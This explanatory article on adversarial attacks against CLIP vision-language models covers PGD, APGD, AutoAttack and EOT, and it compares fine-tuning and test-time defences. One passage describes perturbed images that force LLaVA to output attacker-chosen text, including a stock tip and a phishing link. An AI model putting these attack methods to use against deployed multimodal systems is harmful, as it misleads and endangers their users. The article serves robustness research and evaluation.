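# Test-time adversarial defences for CLIP-style vision-language models and why strong attacks defeat them

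## How CLIP classifies images and why its defence moved to test time

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model scores how well a piece of text fits an image, and a user can turn it into an image classifier by writing down the names of the classes. An attacker who may alter each pixel value by one part in 255, too little for a viewer to notice, can reduce the classifier's accuracy from around 60% to nearly zero. A test-time defence tries to undo such an attack when the model receives the image, without changing the model's weights. It operates on the image, the vector that the model computes from it, or the text that the model compares with the image.

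### Two encoders and a shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. They trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

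CLIP trains on batches of N image-text pairs. Each batch has N × N possible combinations of an image and a text, and only N of them are correct. For every combination, the model computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths. Training raises the N correct similarities and lowers the other N² − N, which is why it is called "contrastive". The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's texts as the options, and each text as a question with the images as the options, then averages the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each question had 32,768 options.

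None of this needs class labels, so CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images with no training on the task. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", encodes the sentences once and stores the embeddings. CLIP then gives a new image the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matches the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The text embeddings are in effect the classifier's weights, so changing the text changes the classifier and can somewhat affect its accuracy. On ImageNet, the "A photo of a" template added 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5.

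To get probabilities, the model passes the similarities through a softmax. In the notation of Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, with slightly simplified symbols:

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\tau s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $t_i$ the sentence for class $i$ and $K$ the number of classes. The temperature $\tau$ scales up the differences between similarities. Radford and colleagues made $\tau$ a trained parameter, initialised at about 14 (1/0.07) and capped at 100.

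In an invented example with three classes, an image has similarity 0.27 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.18 to "truck". With $\tau = 100$ the exponents are 27, 25 and 18. Dividing each exponential by the largest gives 1, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$, which sum to about 1.135. The probabilities are 88.1% for cat, 11.9% for dog and 0.01% for truck. With $\tau = 1$ the same similarities would give 34.6%, 33.9% and 31.6%. Cat ranks first either way, because $\tau$ cannot change the order. But the 88% comes from a cosine difference of only 0.02 between cat and dog. If an attack moves the image embedding just far enough to swap those two similarities, the model assigns 88% to dog.

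### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered within a small budget so that the model misclassifies it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give the usual formal version. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an adversarial image $z$ satisfies

$$\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(f(z), g(t_k)\big) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

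and $z$ must itself be a valid image. The l-infinity norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The budget $\varepsilon$ thus caps each change separately and puts no limit on how many values change.

An 8-bit image stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to the range from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. With a budget of 1/255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to 119 or 121, and with 4/255, to anything from 116 to 124. Schlarmann and colleagues consider 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user could notice 4/255 only by looking closely. But a typical CLIP input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

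The direction of the pixel shifts affects CLIP's accuracy far more than their size. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured plain CLIP's average accuracy over 16 image datasets. It was 61.5% on unaltered images and 61.6% after they added random noise of up to 4/255. They also attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the model's error. This reduced accuracy to 2.7% with a budget of 1/255 and to 0.09% with a budget of 4/255.

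A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends on both the attack and its budget. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured plain CLIP's robust accuracy at 17.4% against PGD with a budget of 1/255, and at 1.7% against the stronger AutoAttack with the same budget. Any reported robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it.

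### The same encoder inside other models

The weakness matters more because it extends beyond image classification. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, each connect a language model to CLIP's frozen image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output each of six sentences chosen by the attacker, including "Sell your stocks." and a phishing link, on 25 images. All 150 attempts succeeded at a budget of 2/255. They ran the attack for 10,000 iterations per image and report that it did much worse with 500.

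An attacker does not need access to the system under attack. Images that the same team had computed against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 cut LLaVA's captioning score from about 115 to 25.5, although the two systems share only the encoder and have different language models. When the researchers replaced that encoder with one they had trained to resist perturbations of 4/255, none of the targeted attacks succeeded, and the language model did not need retraining. Repairing CLIP can therefore help well beyond zero-shot classification, provided that these other systems can still use its embeddings.

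### Adversarial fine-tuning

The classic defence is to attack the model during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. When the model is already pretrained, this is called adversarial fine-tuning. Each step searches within the budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the image encoder to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The text encoder usually stays fixed.

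Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, brought the idea to CLIP with TeCoA, text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Its objective is

$$\min_{f} \sum_{n} \max_{\|z - x_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p(y_n \mid z),$$

which pulls the embedding of each attacked image towards the text embedding of its correct class and away from the others. Keeping the text in the objective is the point. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a synthesis of this literature, standard adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the alignment between images and texts. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points over plain CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the tuning had not touched.

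Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in TeCoA. First, its loss involves only the text embeddings of the training classes, so it does nothing to protect other classes. In their tests, TeCoA training on ImageNet at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered it on a dataset of car models from 77.9% to 50.1%. Second, cosine similarity ignores length, so fine-tuning can change the length of the embeddings arbitrarily without affecting the loss. This harms systems like LLaVA, which use the embeddings at their original length.

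PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the TeCoA loss and adds two terms. The first penalises differences between the tuned model's class probabilities for an attacked image and the original CLIP's probabilities for the same image. This term is zero at the start of training, when the two encoders are identical, and takes effect only as the tuned encoder drifts from the original. The second penalises differences between the tuned model's probabilities for the attacked image and for the clean one. In the paper's ablation, the first term raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Adding the second raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

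FARE, the proposal of Schlarmann and colleagues, drops labels and texts altogether. Its loss for an image $x$ is

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f(z) - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2,$$

the squared distance between the tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If that distance is small, systems built on the old embeddings go on working. The team also proves that no cosine similarity to any text can then change by more than twice the distance between the tuned and original embeddings of the image, divided by the length of the original one. In the cat-and-dog example, an embedding that moves by less than 0.5% of its length shifts each similarity by less than 0.01, too little to close the gap of 0.02. The guarantee is real but tight, and a trained encoder need not meet it on every image.

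Xing and colleagues trained all three methods under the same conditions, at a budget of 1/255, and averaged the results over their 16 datasets. They also fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on clean images only.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| CLIP tuned on clean images | 55.8% | 2.9% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |
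| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 21 points and FARE by about half that. The second row suggests that fine-tuning on a small dataset would lose perhaps six of those points even without attacks on the images. The dataset was TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 64 × 64 images in 200 classes (*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, 2025).

These measurements also come from a competitor, and others have found smaller losses. Wang and colleagues report that PMG-AFT loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while Xing and colleagues report 19. On a larger CLIP encoder with the full ImageNet as training data, Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE's average clean accuracy on other datasets fell from 73.1% to 67.0% when they trained at 2/255, and to 61.1% at 4/255. The robust accuracies are also disputed, and depend heavily on the training data and the attack. All of these experiments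 still show a loss of clean accuracy, and training against larger perturbations increases it. Work on the problem continues. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) returns to training on captioned web images with CLIP's own contrastive loss, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to limit how far the image embeddings drift.

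### The promise of a test-time defence

A test-time defence is meant to make CLIP robust without retraining it or reducing its clean accuracy. The operator leaves the published model unchanged and adds a procedure that runs on each incoming image.

The second promise, preserving clean accuracy, matters more. Nie and colleagues say adversarial fine-tuning requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large models, but the amount for CLIP is modest. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE takes about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. PMG-AFT needs 849 seconds per epoch on two consumer graphics cards, so its ten epochs on TinyImageNet take less than two and a half hours. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to dismiss, because most images that a deployed classifier receives are presumably not under attack. A test-time procedure can in principle avoid that loss. If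 it includes a gate, a test that decides for each image whether to intervene, then any image it leaves unaltered gets the same answer as it would from plain CLIP, and clean accuracy can fall only through the clean images it alters.

In their survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) divide test-time defences by what they change. Some tune the prompt for each image. Others leave every parameter fixed and purify the image or its embedding. This difference affects which models a defence can be used with. A defence that outputs a cleaned image can be used with either LLaVA or a classifier, while one that adjusts the class sentences requires a task with classes.

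In each case, CLIP no longer classifies images alone. Let $C$ be the static model, meaning plain CLIP with its class sentences, and let $D$ be a defence that repairs the image, so that the system's answer for an image $x$ is $C(D(x))$. Besides the frozen weights, $D$ may contain an optimisation loop with its own budget and number of steps, random noise, a threshold for the gate, or a second neural network. An attacker can compute the perturbation against $C$ or against the whole of $C(D(\cdot))$, and the two attacks may give different robust accuracies. In their main experiments, Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all of CLIP's weights and gradients but nothing about what the defender does at test time. They list as a limitation of their method that attacks built around a test-time defence have circumvented such defences on conventional models.

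## How the attacks are computed, from PGD to AutoAttack

An attack on CLIP is an optimisation problem. The attacker leaves the network as it is and searches within the budget for the image that CLIP classifies worst. Accuracy itself is no guide for this search, because most small changes to an image leave the predicted class as it was. The attacker therefore chooses a loss $L$, a smooth function that rises as the correct class loses its lead, and solves

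$$\max_{z}\ L(z, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ is its correct class and $d$ is the number of pixel values. Xing and colleagues note that attacks on CLIP usually use the cross-entropy loss $-\log p(y \mid z)$, which is small when CLIP gives the correct class a high probability.

An attacker who knows CLIP's weights can compute the gradient of this loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the $d$ pixel values. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder.

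### PGD step by step

Projected gradient descent has the name of a minimisation method, although here it climbs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general update, which for an l-infinity budget becomes

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection back into the budget. An attacker carries it out as follows:

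1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient at the current image.
3. Raise every pixel value whose derivative is positive by $\eta$, and lower every value whose derivative is negative by the same amount.
4. Bring back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

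Step 3 uses only the signs of the derivatives. The l-infinity budget caps each value separately, so the loss rises fastest when every value moves the full step.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 2/255. If the derivative stays positive, the first two steps raise the value to 122 and then 124. A third step would raise it to 126, but the projection returns it to 124. If the derivative then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 122.

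A common test for CLIP is ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. Fu and Zhang use it for the comparison in their survey. Nie and colleagues use it for their main results and also run a harder test with 50 steps at 4/255.

### How changes of one level add up

The image in the earlier example had similarity 0.27 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", so cat led by a margin $m$ of 0.02. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order approximation gives the new margin:

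$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\, \delta_i.$$

The attacker can make every term of the sum negative by choosing $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\partial m / \partial x_i)$. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Suppose that every derivative is either +0.0001 or −0.0001, which is an invented figure. Changing one pixel value by 1/255 moves the margin by about 0.0000004, roughly a fifty-thousandth of cat's lead. But changing all 150,528 values of the image lowers the margin by

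$$150{,}528 \times 0.0001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.059,$$

which takes it from 0.02 to −0.039. With $\tau = 100$, and leaving the truck class aside, CLIP now gives dog a probability of about 98%. Changes of a third of a level would already have been enough to make the two classes equal.

Random noise changes the margin far less than the attack does, because its terms mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical change in the margin is $0.0000004 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.00015, which is 388 times smaller than the attacker's change. This cancellation can explain why random noise left CLIP's accuracy intact in Xing and colleagues' tests.

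The encoder is nonlinear, so the approximation based on derivatives at the clean image becomes less accurate as the attack moves further from that image. PGD therefore recomputes the derivatives at each step.

### APGD: letting progress set the step size

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes the attack weaker than it could be. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes, the loss stops rising after a few iterations. Extremely small steps avoid this early plateau but don't give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, and 50-step PGD may be barely stronger than 10-step PGD if the step size is wrong.

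Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, leaves only the number of iterations to the user. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range, so that the search can cross that range in one move. Each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement. At a series of checkpoints, the algorithm then decides whether to halve the step size. For a run of 100 iterations, their formula places the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step is too large if either of these conditions holds:

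- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, 16 successful updates out of 22 are too few, so the step size drops from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. After each reduction, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The early iterations explore the whole perturbation budget, and the later ones refine the best point.

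Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 published image classifiers, none of them CLIP. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best single version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. It fell to 48.5% when they ran APGD with a loss they had designed, so the choice of loss made more difference on these models than the step-size rule.

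### Cross-entropy and CLIP's logit scale

A classifier's raw scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities, are its logits. CLIP's logits are $\ell_i = \tau s_i$, the cosine similarities multiplied by the temperature. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla \ell_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

The first term lowers the correct class's score, and the others raise the scores of the other classes. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1, then $1 - p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are near 0, and the gradient almost vanishes, which attackers call saturation.

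Multiplying every logit by a constant cannot change any prediction, but it can cause saturation. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by constants of up to 1,000 restored the gradients without changing the classifier's decisions, and PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

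CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by a large factor $\tau$. With $\tau = 100$ and two classes, a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity leaves $1 - p_y$ at 0.12, a lead of 0.1 leaves 0.00005, and a lead of 0.2 leaves about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A small gradient does not itself weaken the attack, since PGD uses only its sign, but rounding can. In single precision, a probability of $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ rounds to exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient disappears. In half precision, the other class's probability also rounds to 0, and the attacker has no gradient.

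Few images can stay correctly classified for this reason on plain CLIP, because PGD with cross-entropy already brings its accuracy close to zero. The risk is greater for a defended system whose repairs give the correct class a score far above the others.

A small temperature creates a different problem. With $\tau = 1$, dog and truck have almost equal probabilities for the cat image, so the attack pushes almost as hard towards truck as towards dog, although dog is much closer. The strength of a cross-entropy attack on CLIP therefore depends on $\tau$, but its value is not always clear from papers. Nie and colleagues leave it as a symbol in their formulas, and Xing and colleagues print a softmax with no temperature.

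### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss so that the scale of the logits would have no effect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\frac{\ell_y - \max_{i \neq y} \ell_i}{\ell_{\pi_1} - \ell_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ list the classes from the highest logit to the lowest. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, so the loss becomes positive exactly when the classifier errs. Any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels between numerator and denominator. For the cat image at $\tau = 100$ the logits are 27, 25 and 18, and the loss is $-(27 - 25)/(27 - 18) = -0.22$. At $\tau = 1$ it is also −0.22.

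The denominator also directs the search towards raising the second-ranked class above the first, because the loss is higher when the top two classes are close together and the third is well below them.

AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built from these parts, uses a targeted version. It aims for a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(z, y) = -\frac{\ell_y - \ell_t}{\ell_{\pi_1} - (\ell_{\pi_3} + \ell_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

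The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. This works for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but the formula uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes. PCAM, a medical dataset often used in CLIP evaluations, has only two. The untargeted loss is also undefined on PCAM because it needs at least three classes. Anyone who reports an AutoAttack result for PCAM must therefore have omitted or changed this component. APGD with cross-entropy still works on PCAM. Nie and colleagues, like some other CLIP researchers, use the name AutoAttack for APGD alone.

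### FAB, Square Attack and the worst case over four attacks

The full AutoAttack consists of APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack. The first three use gradients and take 100 iterations per run.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. At each iteration it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat. In the first-order example, the distance from the image to that flat boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives, $0.02 / 15.05 \approx 0.0013$, or a third of a level. FAB moves the image towards the boundary and repeats the calculation there. Each rival class needs its own gradient, which would take too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack again limits the search to nine targets.

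Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, so rounding errors and steps that block differentiation don't affect it. It alters randomly placed squares of the image, queries the classifier and keeps a change only if the loss improves. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein count an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right and all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the accuracy under the most successful single attack, and usually a little lower, because the attacks succeed on different images. They fixed every setting in advance so that the test wouldn't need tuning for each defence. The figures below are the robust accuracies, in per cent, that they reported for four defences on CIFAR-10 with budgets of about 8/255.

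| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Control of the network's level sets | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| A new training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

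For adversarial training, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. The second defence is the classifier with the very large logits, and an evaluator using only cross-entropy would have estimated its robustness at almost twice the actual value. The third appears very robust against cross-entropy but has no robustness at all. The last defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. FAB failed on every image for this defence, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

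AutoAttack was tested on 49 models and found a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported for all but one, where its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable component and was always less than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, while APGD with the cross-entropy loss was up to 89 points behind.

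These results are strong evidence against the usual practice of the time, in which most authors chose and tuned their own attacks. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so its designers recommend it as a minimum test. In their follow-up, Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all on 500 images to 8.0%, less than half of what remained under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

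### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add noise or apply a random transformation, so the same image can receive different answers on different runs. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model under one random draw, and the next draw may undo the attack. The remedy is to maximise the average loss over the random draws $r$. Attackers estimate its gradient from a sample of $m$ draws:

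$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(z, y; r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla L(z, y; r_j).$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein use $m = 20$, which makes each step of the attack 20 times as expensive.

For example, suppose the derivative for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.11 and gives the right sign 81% of the time. If all pixel values behaved this way, one averaged step would raise the expected loss about four times as much as a step from a single draw.

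Croce and Hein also changed the rest of the ensemble for randomised defences. They left out FAB because it returns images on or near the boundary between classes, where a slight random variation can undo the misclassification. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries. Both APGD attacks use untargeted losses. In the published software, the version for randomised defences contains only these two APGD attacks, each with 20 draws per gradient.

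Across nine combinations of randomised defence and budget, this procedure always measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases. For ME-Net, which reconstructs each image from a random selection of its pixels, combined with adversarial training, the reported robust accuracy was 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%. The cross-entropy attack was the strongest component here, possibly because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first misclassification, so the image is more likely to stay misclassified when the defence's random choices change.

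Randomness also complicates the scoring. Croce and Hein classified each adversarial image five times and averaged the results. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard software decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation. If an image fools the defence on 30% of draws, the software can record a success after one draw and not use its remaining attacks to improve the image. The defence may then classify the same image correctly on the next run. Liu and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack underperforms on models with random outputs, and they changed how the software selects its adversarial images. Since September 2021, the original *auto-attack* software has also automatically checked for situations that its standard version may not handle well.

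### Objectives that use CLIP's two encoders

Cross-entropy and DLR work for any classifier. With CLIP, an attacker can also use the shared embedding space to move an image away from one text, towards another text, or away from the image's original position. Nie and colleagues test all three kinds of attack. In the formulas below, $z$ is the attacked image and $t_y$ is the sentence that describes class $y$.

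| Objective | What the attacker optimises | Does it use the true label $y$? |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | maximise $-\log p(y \mid z)$ | Yes |
| Cross-modal | minimise $\cos(f(z), g(t_y))$ | Yes |
| Targeted cross-entropy | minimise $-\log p(y' \mid z)$ for a chosen class $y'$ | Only to ensure that $y' \neq y$ |
| Targeted DLR | maximise $\mathrm{DLR}_{y'}(z, y)$ | Yes |
| Label-free | minimise $\cos(f(z), f(x))$ | No |

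The cross-modal objective lowers the similarity between the image and the correct sentence. It has no softmax, so the logit scale cannot saturate it. But it ignores the other classes. If the perturbation lowers the image's similarity to "dog" as much as to "cat", the prediction stays the same.

A targeted attack aims to make the model give one particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any mistake. An attacker might use one to get a harmless label on a prohibited image.

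The label-free objective needs only the image encoder, so an attacker can use it against captioning systems and other models that have no list of classes. Schlarmann and colleagues use a closely related objective, based on distance, in FARE's training. A label-free attack should start from a random point because the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

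An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use CLIP's own prediction instead. Only the images that CLIP classifies correctly are worth attacking, and for those the prediction is the true label.

At a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reduced plain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.1% or less with every objective. FARE, the fine-tuned encoder, kept between 45.9% and 46.7%, depending on the objective. Results for test-time defences varied much more. With 50 steps of PGD, the defence of Xing and colleagues kept 2.7% accuracy against the cross-modal objective and 25.4% against the targeted one. The order was reversed for Nie and colleagues' own defence, which kept 60.3% against the cross-modal objective and 46.9% against the targeted one. Testing with only one objective could make either defence look considerably better than it is.

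### Gradient masking and the meaning of a failed attack

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless to the attack although adversarial examples still exist. The large logits masked gradients because rounding turned them into zeros. The k-winners-take-all network still had gradients, but they gave little information about its output because that output jumps. Random defences can have a similar effect on an attacker who computes only one gradient per step.

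A successful attack proves that a model is not robust on an image, because the attacker can show the altered image and the wrong answer. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because a robust model must classify every permitted version of the image correctly. Even at a budget of 1/255, with pixel values restricted to whole levels, an image of 150,528 values has up to $3^{150{,}528}$ versions, and ten steps of PGD examine about ten of them. A failed attack is informative only because the gradient normally leads PGD to the worst versions. If a defence spoils the gradient, there is no longer that reason to trust the result.

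*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) attributes many overestimates of robustness to evaluators who ran existing attacks for too few iterations or with unsuitable settings, and others to defences that obscured their gradients. Evaluators can't distinguish either problem from real robustness by looking only at the final accuracy.

A few comparisons can reveal the difference. Very different results with the cross-entropy and DLR losses suggest saturation. A gradient attack has far more information than Square Attack and should normally do better, so it is a warning sign if Square Attack clearly outperforms it. This evidence is not conclusive, because Square Attack also did best on most of the handwritten-digit models that Croce and Hein tested, including adversarially trained ones. Another warning sign is that an attack works better with very large steps. PGD with a step of $2\varepsilon$ was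 usually worse than with smaller steps, but it beat APGD on several defences that seemed to mask their gradients. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps works as a partly informed random search.

Proving robustness requires a different method, which uses the network's structure to derive a guarantee that covers every permitted image at once. Croce and Hein's collection includes one model with such a guarantee, a classifier for handwritten digits. Its robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within this 0.64-point range.

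Test-time defences can interfere with gradients in several ways at once. A gate applies a threshold, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Random noise makes any single gradient unreliable, and differentiating through a repair loop means backpropagating through every optimisation step. An attack on the static model $C$ avoids these difficulties because plain CLIP has usable gradients. But even if the images it finds fail against the whole system $C(D(\cdot))$, other images within the same perturbation budget may succeed.

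## Pooling altered views of an image and tuning the prompt

PGD fits its perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels. A flip or a slight crop leaves a cat recognisable but moves the perturbation away from the positions it was designed for. Many test-time defences therefore classify several altered copies of the image, called views, and combine the results. Test-time prompt tuning uses the same views to adjust the class sentences for each image.

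### Noise, low-pass filters and crops

The simplest alteration is random noise. Xing and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 4/255 to images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 1/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 2.7% to only 3.9%, although the noise could be four times as large as the perturbation. When the attack budget was 4/255, accuracy with the noise was 0.06%.

Random changes mostly cancel out. In the cat-and-dog example, uniform noise of up to 4/255 typically shifts the margin by about 0.00035, less than 1% of the 0.039 lead the attack gave dog. The attacker's pattern also remains in the image, since random values are as likely to add to it as to subtract from it. Xing and colleagues found that small noise moves the embedding of an attacked image even less than that of a clean one, and used this in their defence.

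A low-pass filter removes part of the adversarial pattern by weakening the image's high spatial frequencies, which carry fine texture and sharp edges. Nie and colleagues found that an attack confined to low frequencies needs a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency changes do at 2/255. Attacks therefore concentrate on the frequencies that the filter weakens. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, filtering raised average robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 1/255 from about 1% to 34.5%.

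Filtering also removes real detail. Averaged across the paper's results for the 16 datasets, clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.4%, although the paper's summary row gives 56.7%. Under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255, robust accuracy with the filter was 37.4% on general objects but only 11.3% on fine-grained classes such as pet breeds and car models.

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages CLIP's predictions over flips and crops. Xing and colleagues used nine views: a flipped copy, four crops and the flipped version of each crop. Suppose CLIP gives an attacked cat photograph a 2% probability of being a cat, but gives three crops of it 70%, 60% and 80%. The average is 53%, so TTE predicts "cat" even though CLIP is almost certain that the uncropped image shows a dog.

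In Xing and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, which uses coarser 32-pixel patches, TTE reached 33.3% robust accuracy at 1/255 and slightly improved clean accuracy. The standard deviation of robust accuracy over three runs was 4.0 points, and 7.3 points on one dataset of pet breeds, compared with 0.13 points for clean accuracy. A single run is therefore a poor estimate of TTE's robustness. At 4/255, average robust accuracy fell to 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

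Crops may differ in how well they disrupt the attack, which would explain the instability. In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that the attack still fools CLIP on some views of an image, while CLIP classifies others correctly and with confidence. A plain average weights both equally. Most of the methods below try to find the views that CLIP classifies correctly or to make better use of them.

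### Correcting the embedding with AOM and ATAC

Instead of averaging predictions, a defence can use the views to correct the image's embedding. Tong and colleagues proposed AOM, anchor-guided one-step linear movement, in 2025. As *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes it, AOM encodes copies of the image with Gaussian noise, averages their embeddings into an anchor $a$, and moves the original embedding towards it:

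$$f' = f(x) + \lambda\,(a - f(x)),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far to move. This needs no gradients and no change to the prompt.

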